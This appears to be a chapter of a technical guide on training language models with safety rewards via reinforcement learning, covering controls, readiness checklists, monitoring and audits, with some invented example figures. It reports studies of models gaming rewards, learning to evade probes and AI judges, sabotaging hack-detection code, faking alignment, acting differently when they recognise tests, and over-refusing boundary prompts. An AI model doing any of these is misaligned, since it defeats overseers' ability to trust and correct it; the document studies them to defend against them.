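A pilot run uses the full setup at a small scale, perhaps 500 prompts and 60 steps. It catches ordinary mistakes, such as a length limit that cuts answers off before they reach the grader, or a reward component with the wrong sign. It can't rule out reward hacking, which may take hundreds of steps to appear.

Even if the pilot model is safer than the starting model, the safety reward may not be the cause. Control runs change one thing and keep the prompts, number of steps and settings the same where possible.

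| Control run | Change | What it separates out |
|---|---|---|
| No safety component | Remove the safety score and keep the rest of the reward | The effect of the other components and the choice of prompts |
| Supervised only | Fine-tune on good answers, with no reinforcement learning | Whether reinforcement learning adds anything |
| Random reward | Replace the total reward with a coin toss | The effect of the training procedure itself |

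The supervised control can change the conclusion we draw from a paper's results. Beacon took its reference answers from ThinkSafe, which only fine-tunes on them. On Qwen3-8B, Beacon's average error is 13.6 points lower than plain GRPO's but only 2.6 points lower than ThinkSafe's. Supervised fine-tuning alone therefore achieves most of Beacon's gain over GRPO.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Its score on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Such rewards often didn't help Llama and OLMo models.

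A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the training must have drawn out something that the Qwen model could already do. One candidate was its habit of reasoning in Python code, which became more common during training. The team attributed the direction of the change to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, an update gains nothing by raising a token from 1% to above 1.2%, but it can raise a token from 90% to 100%. Random updates can therefore reinforce what the model was already likely to do.

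Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They gave the same model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed more than half of the questions word for word, so it had probably seen them before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

Neither study tested safety, but a model that learned to refuse in earlier training might similarly refuse more after further GRPO with any reward. If a random reward produces half of the improvement, the team should credit the safety reward with at most the other half, and try a second model family before drawing a general conclusion.

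### Checking the environment

A chat model's environment is little more than the software that passes text between the policy and the grader. An agent's environment also includes files, tools, tests and perhaps a network, and the agent may be able to use any of these to earn the reward without doing the task.

The team should look for these loopholes before the run starts. It can give a person and a capable agent a day to try to get full marks by cheating, for example by editing the tests, finding the answer key or writing to the file where the grader stores its score. Fixing a loophole is better than relying on the grader to penalize it, because the grader will miss some cases.

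Code that the policy writes should run in a container, a restricted environment that can't reach the team's other files. The container should have no network access unless the task needs it, and then a list of permitted addresses is safer than an open connection. The grader should run separately, with its own permissions, so that the policy's code can't change it.

The logs should contain every prompt, rollout and component score, along with the versions of the grader and its instructions. Without the separate scores, the team can't later work out which component caused a change. The team also needs to be able to return to an earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint that omits the state of the training algorithm may load without errors and then train differently, so the team should restore one, compare its answers on fixed prompts with the original model's, and continue training for a few steps.

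### OpenAI's requirements in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company changed its rules after its agents hacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July. The company also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattack ability in its risk framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale.

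OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model and for software that a model's output could compromise. It designed the network so that compromising one workload or service isn't enough to reach the internet. OpenAI keeps running simulated attacks on these barriers to find weaknesses.

Its earlier monitoring covered the work it considered highest-risk, but not every training run that used tools. The new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its model Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which read the actions and any available reasoning. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to generate the monitored output.

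OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, a real breach could continue for about an hour. But the teams know in advance that they should pause if they are unsure, which matters because stopping a large run is expensive and somebody will usually have a plausible reason to delay.

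### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

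According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, people and AI agents should review the training data, and graders should penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. Write-once storage should hold the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them before an investigation.

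Several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review the argument, and each should have a veto. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that responsibility for the safety case should count in the performance reviews of those who lead the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI also wants to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading another model, because rolling back the original model doesn't undo its influence on other models.

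The proposal also asks for written dissents, in which people explain beforehand how the run might go wrong. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes, and wanted an attempted breach to count as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. He is right about attempts, at least for deciding whether to resume a run, because a blocked escape is evidence about the policy as well as the safeguards.

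By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. The company considered training frontier models responsible only if they had no live internet access. These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its practice, but some outside scrutiny has begun. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months and to publish a report on whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight.

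### What a small run needs

A university group training an open 8-billion-parameter chat model faces different risks. Chen and colleagues trained models up to that size on four A100 GPUs, with 72 rollouts per step for 4,500 steps, or 324,000 rollouts. Such a model can't break into anything if it only writes text during training, so the group doesn't need detectors on its internal activity, security staff on call or 20% extra computing power.

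Any group can adopt some of the frontier requirements with very little effort. It can keep the reasoning away from the grader, store transcripts where the training code can't overwrite them, and practise restoring a checkpoint. It can also ask a colleague outside the project to write one page on how the run will probably fail, and name somebody who has the authority to say no. Naming that person is awkward in a small group, where the person who designed the run is often also in charge.

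If the policy runs code or uses tools, the group needs a container and a closed network, even if the model is small. If the aim is to train a model that attacks other models or misbehaves on purpose, the group should also decide who may copy the weights before training starts.

### The checklist

A readiness criterion is a condition, with a test and a threshold, that the team must meet before the full run starts. The thresholds marked "illustrative" are reasonable starting points for a small or medium-sized run, and a team should change them to suit the harm at stake.

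| Criterion | Test | Threshold | Basis | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Two people label 200 prompts separately | They agree on at least 90% | Illustrative | Clarify the behaviour policy and relabel |
| Reward ranking | Compute the total reward for answers that people have ranked | At most 5% of pairs in the wrong order, and no unsafe answer above a safe one | Illustrative | Change the weights or the form of the reward |
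| Graders | Use a gold set and stress tests | At most 10% of unsafe answers missed and 5% of good ones flagged; no alteration adds more than 5 points to either | Illustrative | Rewrite the instructions or replace the grader |
| Length | Pad 200 answers and score them again | Padding raises at most 5% of the scores | Illustrative | Fix the grader first, then consider a length term |
| Learning signal | Sample eight rollouts per prompt from the starting model | At least 30% mixed groups for each kind of harmful or boundary prompt | Illustrative | Add reference answers or supervised training |
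| Controls | Run the pilot and three controls with two random seeds each | The pilot gives fewer unsafe answers than every control, by more than the seeds differ | Illustrative | Find the cause of the gain, or use the simpler method |
| Environment | Spend a day trying to cheat and to reach the network; restore a checkpoint | No attempt succeeds, and the restored model behaves the same | No live internet: published by OpenAI for frontier training. Rest: illustrative | Close the loophole and repeat the test |
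| Held-out tests | Search for shared prompts and calculate the confidence interval | No overlap, and an interval no wider than 5 points either way | Illustrative | Replace or enlarge the test |
| Stopping rules | Trigger a false alarm | The run pauses unless somebody clears the alarm within 30 minutes | Time limit: published by OpenAI for frontier models. Automatic pause: OpenAI's proposal | Repair the alarm before starting |
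| Person who decides | Ask who can refuse to start the run | One named person outside the training team has that power in writing | Veto: proposed by OpenAI, for several senior reviewers. One person: illustrative | Don't start |

No published standard appears to set numerical thresholds for starting a run with a safety reward. OpenAI's rules concern containment and oversight but don't specify how accurate a grader must be or how many groups must be mixed. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still calling for common industry standards on 30 November 2026. OpenAI wanted the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

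The threshold of 30% mixed groups corresponds to a p of about 4.4% with eight rollouts, if all the prompts are equally hard. Below that threshold, most of the computing time spent on harmful prompts is wasted. A team with plenty of GPUs could accept a lower figure. Relaxing the limits for graders would be much less sensible, because more training makes a grader's mistakes worse.

### Applying the checklist

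The company with the 8-billion-parameter chat model has chosen a reward that adds a gated helpfulness term to a safety term, and it now works through the table. These results are invented.

| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The two people agree on 188 of 200 prompts (94%) | Pass |
| Reward ranking | 3% of pairs in the wrong order, with no unsafe answer above a safe one | Pass |
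| Graders | 7% of unsafe answers missed, 4% of good ones flagged; the worst alteration adds 3 points | Pass |
| Length | Padding raises 4 of 200 scores (2%) | Pass |
| Learning signal | Mixed groups: 57% for plain harmful prompts, 15% for disguised ones, 49% for boundary prompts | Fail |
| Controls | Not yet run | Waiting |
| Environment | No tools or network; the restored checkpoint behaves the same | Pass |
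| Held-out tests | 600 boundary and 600 harmful prompts, no overlap, interval at most 4 points either way | Pass |
| Stopping rules | The test alarm pauses the run after 30 minutes | Pass |
| Person who decides | The head of another team | Pass |

The failure would have been easy to miss. Of the 2,000 harmful prompts, 800 are plain requests that the model handles safely 90% of the time. The other 1,200 are disguised, and it handles them safely only 2% of the time. Overall, 32% of the groups are mixed, which would pass. Applying the formula to the average p of 0.37 predicts that 98% will be mixed. We can see that the policy can learn very little from the disguised prompts only if we count their mixed groups separately.

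Groups of 32 would raise the share of mixed groups for disguised prompts to 48%. But they would add 28,800 rollouts to the 40,000 in each pass through the data, and 98% of the rollouts for those prompts would still be unsafe. The company instead writes safe reference answers for 300 of the disguised prompts and fine-tunes the model on them. The model now answers the other 900 safely 15% of the time, which is enough to make about 73% of their groups mixed. However, it also refuses 14% of boundary prompts, up from 8%.

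The company therefore returns to the original model and repeats the fine-tuning, adding 300 helpful answers to boundary prompts from the training set. Only 12% of the new model's answers to the disguised prompts are safe, but that is enough to make 64% of the groups mixed, and boundary refusals fall back to 9%. This model is a better starting point even though the learning signal is weaker.

Because the starting model has changed, the company samples new answers and repeats the grader and length checks on them. It keeps the original model as the reference for the KL penalty on harmless prompts, since the fine-tuned model refuses slightly more often. Then it runs the pilot and the controls, starting each from the fine-tuned model, and compares them on the tuning tests. The supervised control continues the fine-tuning with more reference answers.

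| Run | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Boundary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 31% | 9% |
| No safety component | 35% | 5% |
| Supervised only | 27% | 10% |
| Random reward | 30% | 9% |
| Full reward | 22% | 7% |

Two seeds of the same run differ by up to 3 points on unsafe answers, and the full reward scores 5 points better than the next-best reward. The head of the other team looks at the results and reads 50 of the pilot's answers. She approves the full run on the condition that it pauses if refusals of boundary prompts exceed 12%.

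## Monitoring the run and checking the trained model

The training reward is the easiest number to watch during the run, but it is a poor measure of safety because training raises it whether or not the model gets safer. The grader may also make more mistakes as the policy changes. The team needs other measurements to compare with the reward.

### What to record at each checkpoint

Hacking can spread through most of a policy's answers within 100 steps, so a check every 20 to 50 steps is reasonable.

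| Record | Warning pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward component, by kind of prompt | One rises while another falls | The weights or the normalisation favour the easier component |
| Safety score from an independent grader | Flat or falling while the training reward rises | The policy is exploiting the training grader |
| Refusals of harmful, boundary and ordinary prompts | Harmful and boundary refusals rise together | The policy is reacting to surface cues |
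| Length of reasoning and answers, and the share cut off at the limit | Length rises but the independent score doesn't | The grader or the training formula favours length |
| Divergence from the reference model | A sudden jump | The policy has found a new behaviour, good or bad |
| Share of groups with no reward differences | Rises while the reward is low | Every answer to those prompts fails |
| 50 rollouts that people read | The same phrases in answers to unrelated prompts | The policy has learned a stock answer |

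When the reward is high, a rising share of groups without reward differences may mean that the policy has mastered those prompts. But the policy may instead have learned an answer that the grader always scores highly, so people should read some of those rollouts too.

The independent grader should score prompts that the policy doesn't train on. The company will use these scores to choose a checkpoint, so the final evaluation needs a different grader.

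Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show why it helps to record several measures. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions, but deliberately rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose steadily while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. The share of responses with a readable answer also fell, from 90% to 10.9%. Responses had grown from 136 tokens to about 250, and the software cut them off at 256. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, so most responses were cut off before they reached it. Without the data on readable answers and response length, the drop in accuracy could have looked as if the model had forgotten the law.

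Of the roughly 35 answers that remained, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training. This sample is too small to show an improvement, but it suggests that the model was mostly failing to give answers rather than losing knowledge. The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, which a test with a longer limit could show.

### Over-optimisation

In over-optimisation, the training reward keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by this model, then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

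For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula, where d is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point:

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains run out. The score peaks where its slope is zero:

ln d = α ÷ β − 1

If α is 1, the peak comes at a divergence of about 20 when β is 0.4 and about 106 when β is 0.3. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training. In the experiments, α stayed about the same for reward models of every size and only β changed.

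Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It made the score level off earlier, much as stopping early would, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a team can't use the divergence at which best-of-n starts to fail as a stopping point for training.

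Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from M human comparisons. They prove an upper limit, assuming that the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

largest gain = σ × √(2 × min(divergence, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If M is 100,000 and p is 1, the logarithm is about 12.2, and a divergence above that can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would increase the largest possible gain by only 9%. A formula of this form fitted the paper's experiments closely, but they used best-of-n sampling and a related method instead of reinforcement learning. The result is a reason not to expect much from collecting more comparisons, but it can't be used to choose the step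 at which to stop.

The same rise and fall appears with current methods. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to grade answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader that costs 20 times as much per token, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak.

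A grader that is always too strict would lower the whole curve by the same amount, so a fixed bias can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises. But the stronger grader's errors might change as the policy changes, so Yang and colleagues also looked at which criteria the training grader wrongly marked as met. They found signs of template-like shortcuts.

The proposed remedy leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always adds to the reward. All rollouts for one prompt are graded on the same criteria. Between steps 400 and 600, leaving out about half raised the stronger grader's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. But the ordinary runs had peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, so stopping them at their peaks would have given higher scores than the remedy did, though a peak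 is partly luck.

Not every flawed reward produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which does no harm because it still ranks the answers correctly. Quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover. One bad checkpoint is a reason to test again with more prompts before abandoning a run.

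### Choosing among five checkpoints

Suppose the company saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The reward can reach 2. An independent grader scores answers to 600 harmful and 600 boundary prompts. These figures are invented.

| Step | Training reward | Unsafe answers | Boundary prompts refused | Mean tokens | Divergence | Groups with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.21 | 19% | 7% | 210 | 4 | 31% |
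| 200 | 1.38 | 13% | 8% | 220 | 9 | 36% |
| 300 | 1.49 | 9% | 9% | 235 | 15 | 43% |
| 400 | 1.58 | 8% | 11% | 290 | 24 | 52% |
| 500 | 1.66 | 12% | 14% | 410 | 38 | 61% |

Up to step 300, the reward and the independent score agree. Step 400 has the fewest unsafe answers, but with 600 prompts a difference of one point could easily be chance. Answers have also become longer, and the model refuses more boundary prompts. People who read 50 answers from each checkpoint find the same warning about responsible use at the start of 2 answers from step 300 and 11 from step 400.

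The reward is highest at step 500, but unsafe answers have increased by four points, slightly more than chance would usually produce. Boundary refusals have also passed the 12% limit, so the run pauses. The company keeps the checkpoint from step 300. A team that cared much more about harm than about refusals might prefer step 400, but it should first test both checkpoints on more prompts.

Resuming from step 300 with the same reward would probably produce the same result. The company should first repeat the disclaimer stress test with this warning, and correct the training grader if the warning raises its scores.

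### Penalising or discarding hacked rollouts

If a monitor can detect hacking, the software can subtract a penalty from the flagged rollout's reward during training, or discard the rollout so that the policy doesn't learn from it. The most detailed comparison is *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The model didn't write out its reasoning.

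| Environment | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles | Redefine the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer, or 0.5 for agreeing only with the patient | Accept the patient's wrong suggestion |
| Biography | Number of facts, share that are true, and writing quality | Add invented facts |

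Suppose one of four rollouts in the coding environment hacks the tests, one solves the problem and two fail. The table shows their advantages if the monitor catches the hack and the penalty is 3. The last column assumes that the software recalculates the advantages from the remaining rollouts.

| Rollout | Reward | No response | Penalty | Discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 3.5 | +1 | −0.58 | No update |
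| Correct solution | 3.5 | +1 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Wrong solution | 0.5 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Wrong solution | 0.5 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

Penalizing the hacks that the monitor catches and discarding them both work here, but they differ if all four rollouts are hacks and the monitor misses two that are disguised. With the penalty, the disguised hacks get +1 and the obvious ones get −1, so training directly teaches the policy to disguise its hacks. If the software discards the obvious hacks, the remaining two have equal rewards and the policy learns nothing from them. Discarding can still reinforce a disguised hack when the group also contains wrong solutions.

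Wong and colleagues tried two kinds of monitor, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a larger language model (Qwen3 235B) that judged the output. When they simply penalised flagged rollouts in the coding environment, the model still learned to hack in most runs.

They compared these monitors with simulated ones that knew the truth but made random errors. The simulated monitors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because a policy can't learn to exploit random errors. With 90% accuracy and a model that solves 35% of problems honestly, the average rewards are:

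hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

trying to solve the problem: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

If the monitor is equally accurate on hacks and honest attempts, the two averages are equal when:

accuracy = 1 − (share of problems solved honestly ÷ 2)

At a solve rate of 35%, hacking yields more reward once accuracy drops below 82.5%. At 50%, the threshold is 75%. This is a rough guide, since GRPO compares rollouts for one prompt at a time, but it suggests that easier problems should reduce hacking, and they did. Every unmonitored run learned to hack on problems that the starting model solved 20% of the time. On problems it solved 49% of the time, 60% of runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later.

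### Do penalties teach evasion?

The usual objection to penalties is that a model may learn to avoid the monitor and keep hacking. In the coding experiments, this happened with both kinds of monitor. Policies trained against the probe first used hacks that it already missed. After hacking had become common, their activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score for the same text. This shift might also stop other tools that read activations from working, even though nothing looks different in the output.

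The language-model judge had simpler weaknesses. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs but 29% in runs with the judge. Printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's errors, so no single trick explains the evasion.

A second judge may not catch a policy that has learned to fool the first, because the same tricks can work on judges that weren't used in training. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, while that of three other judges not used in those runs fell by 30% to 34%. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although all four had scored similarly on the test beforehand.

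Light or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking at all, and stronger ones reduced it but shifted the model's activations more. With the strongest penalty, which was doubled and scaled to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into returning only wrong answers. Discarding rollouts prevented the shift in activations, but policies still found hacks that the probe missed. With the language-model judge, discarding rollouts did not help.

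Wong and colleagues then improved the monitors for the other two environments. They made the monitors flag more rollouts and used easier training examples. They also replaced the language-model judge with a stronger one and discarded the rollouts that the probe flagged instead of penalising them.

| Environment | Monitor | Change in hacking, compared with unmonitored training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | −22.4 points |
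| Medical chat | Stronger judge | −23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | −9 points |
| Biography | Stronger judge | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of quality. For biographies, the probe caught 68% of hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run. These results come from one small model and known loopholes. A monitor for an unknown hack would probably do worse, and the team says that monitoring can't replace careful design of the environment.

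*Steering RL Training*, an earlier post by the same group, reported more optimistic results for penalties, which reduced hacking to 0%. That experiment used only three seeds and a probe trained on examples of the same hack. In the later study, a probe trained on hacks from three runs also suppressed hacking on new seeds, but the models' activations still shifted, which the hacking rate alone would not have shown.

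*Countdown-Code* (2026) supports using penalties when the detector is reliable. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, larger penalties also reduced hacking on two other sets of coding problems, from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. Removing hacked examples from the supervised training data kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. This filtering takes fewer resources than monitoring a whole run, so a team should do it first.

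Another approach needs no monitor, so the model has none to evade. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a KL penalty on only the model's predictions for the prompt, which leaves the response free to change. Across three tasks, hacking stayed below 3% with this penalty, compared with up to 100% under standard training. The penalty may not work as well with safety rewards, where it is still untested.

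If a team trains against a monitor, it should keep a second monitor out of the reward. It should treat a drop in flagged rollouts as a real improvement only if people who read unflagged rollouts agree that the model's behavior has improved.

### When misbehaviour spreads beyond the task

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that a policy that learns to cheat on coding tests can also misbehave well beyond those tests. The team taught a model about possible hacks, through training documents or its prompt, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. Once the model had learned to hack, it also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

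After ordinary safety training on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared, presumably because the model no longer learned to associate hacking with breaking rules.

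Inoculation prompting is less reliable at preventing the hack itself. *Steering RL Training* found only modest protection that varied widely between runs. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking once the instruction was removed, but the model did worse on the real task than it did with penalties. The method is therefore best kept for loopholes that a team suspects but can't find.

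Because Anthropic's team told the model about the hacks, the study shows what can happen but not how often it happens when the model isn't told about them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the GPT-OSS models generalized hacking to new coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did, so the experiments on Qwen3-4B may understate how far hacking spreads in other models.

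Earlier safety training offers some protection, but how much depends on the environment. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using simulated users' satisfaction as the reward. Half of the users wanted encouragement to do something harmful or agreement with their politics. The other half gave more sensible feedback. They measured harm by how much worse the model behaved towards the first half. In one example, a user who hoped to become a fashion model was considering smoking to stay thin, and the chat model replied, "Go for it!"

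The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and the harm it learned to do. A value of +1 would mean that larger models always did more harm, and −1 that they always did less.

| Environment | Correlation with size |
|---|---|
| Life coach for people with ongoing problems | −0.84 |
| General chatbot giving advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general chatbot's environment step by step. Telling the chatbot to act as a therapist removed the link between model size and harm. The pattern came close to the life coach's only when they also explicitly described vulnerable users and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to a clear warning that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user who only sounds eager for approval.

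Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, which suggests that the protection came from safety training rather than size. However, the models' behavior before the run didn't show how well protected they were. Three Qwen models all started with no measurable harm, but the 4-billion-parameter one later became more harmful than the two smaller ones. Most standard safety benchmarks didn't predict the outcome either. A sycophancy benchmark predicted it for the general chatbot but not for the life coach.

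These correlations come from only 11 models and three simulated environments, so they may not hold elsewhere. They are still enough to show that clean answers from the starting model don't prove that a run is safe, and that a team should repeat its safety tests whenever it changes the role or the users in an environment.

### Checking the finished model

When the run is over, the company tests the chosen checkpoint on its held-out prompts and compares it with the original model, not just with the fine-tuned one that started the run. Otherwise it would miss any damage from the fine-tuning. It also has another model play a persistent user for five turns, since people rarely give up after one refusal. These results are invented too:

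| Check | Original model | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to single harmful messages | 63% | 11% |
| Boundary prompts refused | 8% | 10% |
| Conversations with an unsafe answer by the fifth turn | 74% | 29% |
| Correct answers to 1,000 knowledge and mathematics questions | 68% | 67% |

The 11% is slightly higher than the 9% that led the company to choose this checkpoint, as expected after picking a good score from five. The model does worst in long conversations, probably because all the training prompts were single messages. The company could add conversations to the training data and then audit the model on new ones.

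If the model will use tools, it also needs tests in which it can actually delete a file or send a message, with a program checking what happened. These tests are essential even when the safety training used only chat, because Anthropic found that a model can pass every chat test and still sabotage code. The tests should include harmful tasks and harmless ones that look risky.

For a known loophole, the tests should measure hacking with the loophole open and ability with it closed. Wong and colleagues also renamed the test function in their evaluation. Without this change, a model that had only memorised the old name would have looked like one that had learned to hack in general.

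### When the model recognises the test

A low failure rate is harder to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about principles against deception before acting. They then measured covert actions, such as withholding important information or deliberately doing badly on a task, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

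However, the models' reasoning often included statements that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more common when they weakened it. They couldn't rule out that test awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

A calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests that it recognises and 15% of those that it doesn't:

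measured rate = share recognised × 2% + share not recognised × 15%

If the model recognises 20% of tests before training, its measured failure rate is 12.4%. If it recognises 80% afterwards, the rate is 4.6%. The measured rate falls by almost two thirds, although the model would behave exactly as before in any situation it took to be real. These figures are invented, and the fall in the actual study was much larger, so test awareness would need to have a large effect to account for all of it.

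Sorting transcripts by whether the model mentions a test helps only partly, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A stronger check is to run the same task in several versions, some with obvious signs of a test and others built from records of real use with private details removed. If the model fails more often in the realistic versions, those results are the better guide to its behaviour after release.

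The same check can reveal other conditions that good behaviour depends on. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) states in its full title that "common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers". A team that used inoculation prompting should therefore test the finished model with the training instruction, without it, and with prompts that resemble it.

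## Using reinforcement learning to audit models

Handwritten tests cover only the triggers for misbehaviour that somebody thought of. An investigator model, rewarded when another model misbehaves, can search for other triggers. It writes prompts, the other model (the target) answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer shows the behaviour the auditors are looking for. Training changes only the investigator's parameters, so the auditors can study the fault in the original target.

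### What the investigator should be rewarded for

A reward for unsafe answers alone produces finds that nobody can use. Suppose the company audits its chat model for bad advice about medicines, and the investigator writes four prompts. Each prompt gets a score from 0 to 1 for whether the target misbehaved, how much the prompt resembles something a real user would write, and how much it differs from earlier finds. (The scores are invented.)

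| Prompt | Behaviour | Realism | Variety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the target to repeat a harmful sentence | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary question, close to an earlier find | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary question of a new kind | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary question that gets good advice | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

If the reward counts only behaviour, the instruction to repeat a sentence scores highest, although it shows little more than that the target can copy text. If the reward counts behaviour and realism but not variety, the investigator does best by rewording one finding for the rest of the run. Adding all three scores ranks the question that found nothing above the question that repeated a real finding. Multiplying them gives the ranking the company wants. It works well here because a contrived finding is of little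 use to the auditors, however bad the target's answer is.

When the behaviour is rare, the judge's false positives can outnumber the real finds, just as false flags can in a safety run. The investigator earns the same reward for both, so training can teach it mainly to produce false positives.

Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, ran into this problem in *WeirdChat*. They searched six open-weight models automatically and catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour. Some are fairly harmless, such as answering an English question in Russian, while others include encouraging self-harm. An early version of their self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, an error that an ordinary gold set would probably have missed. To correct such errors, people labelled transcripts that the search had already turned up,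 and a language model rewrote the judge's instructions wherever the human and judge labels disagreed. They repeated this until the labels matched consistently.

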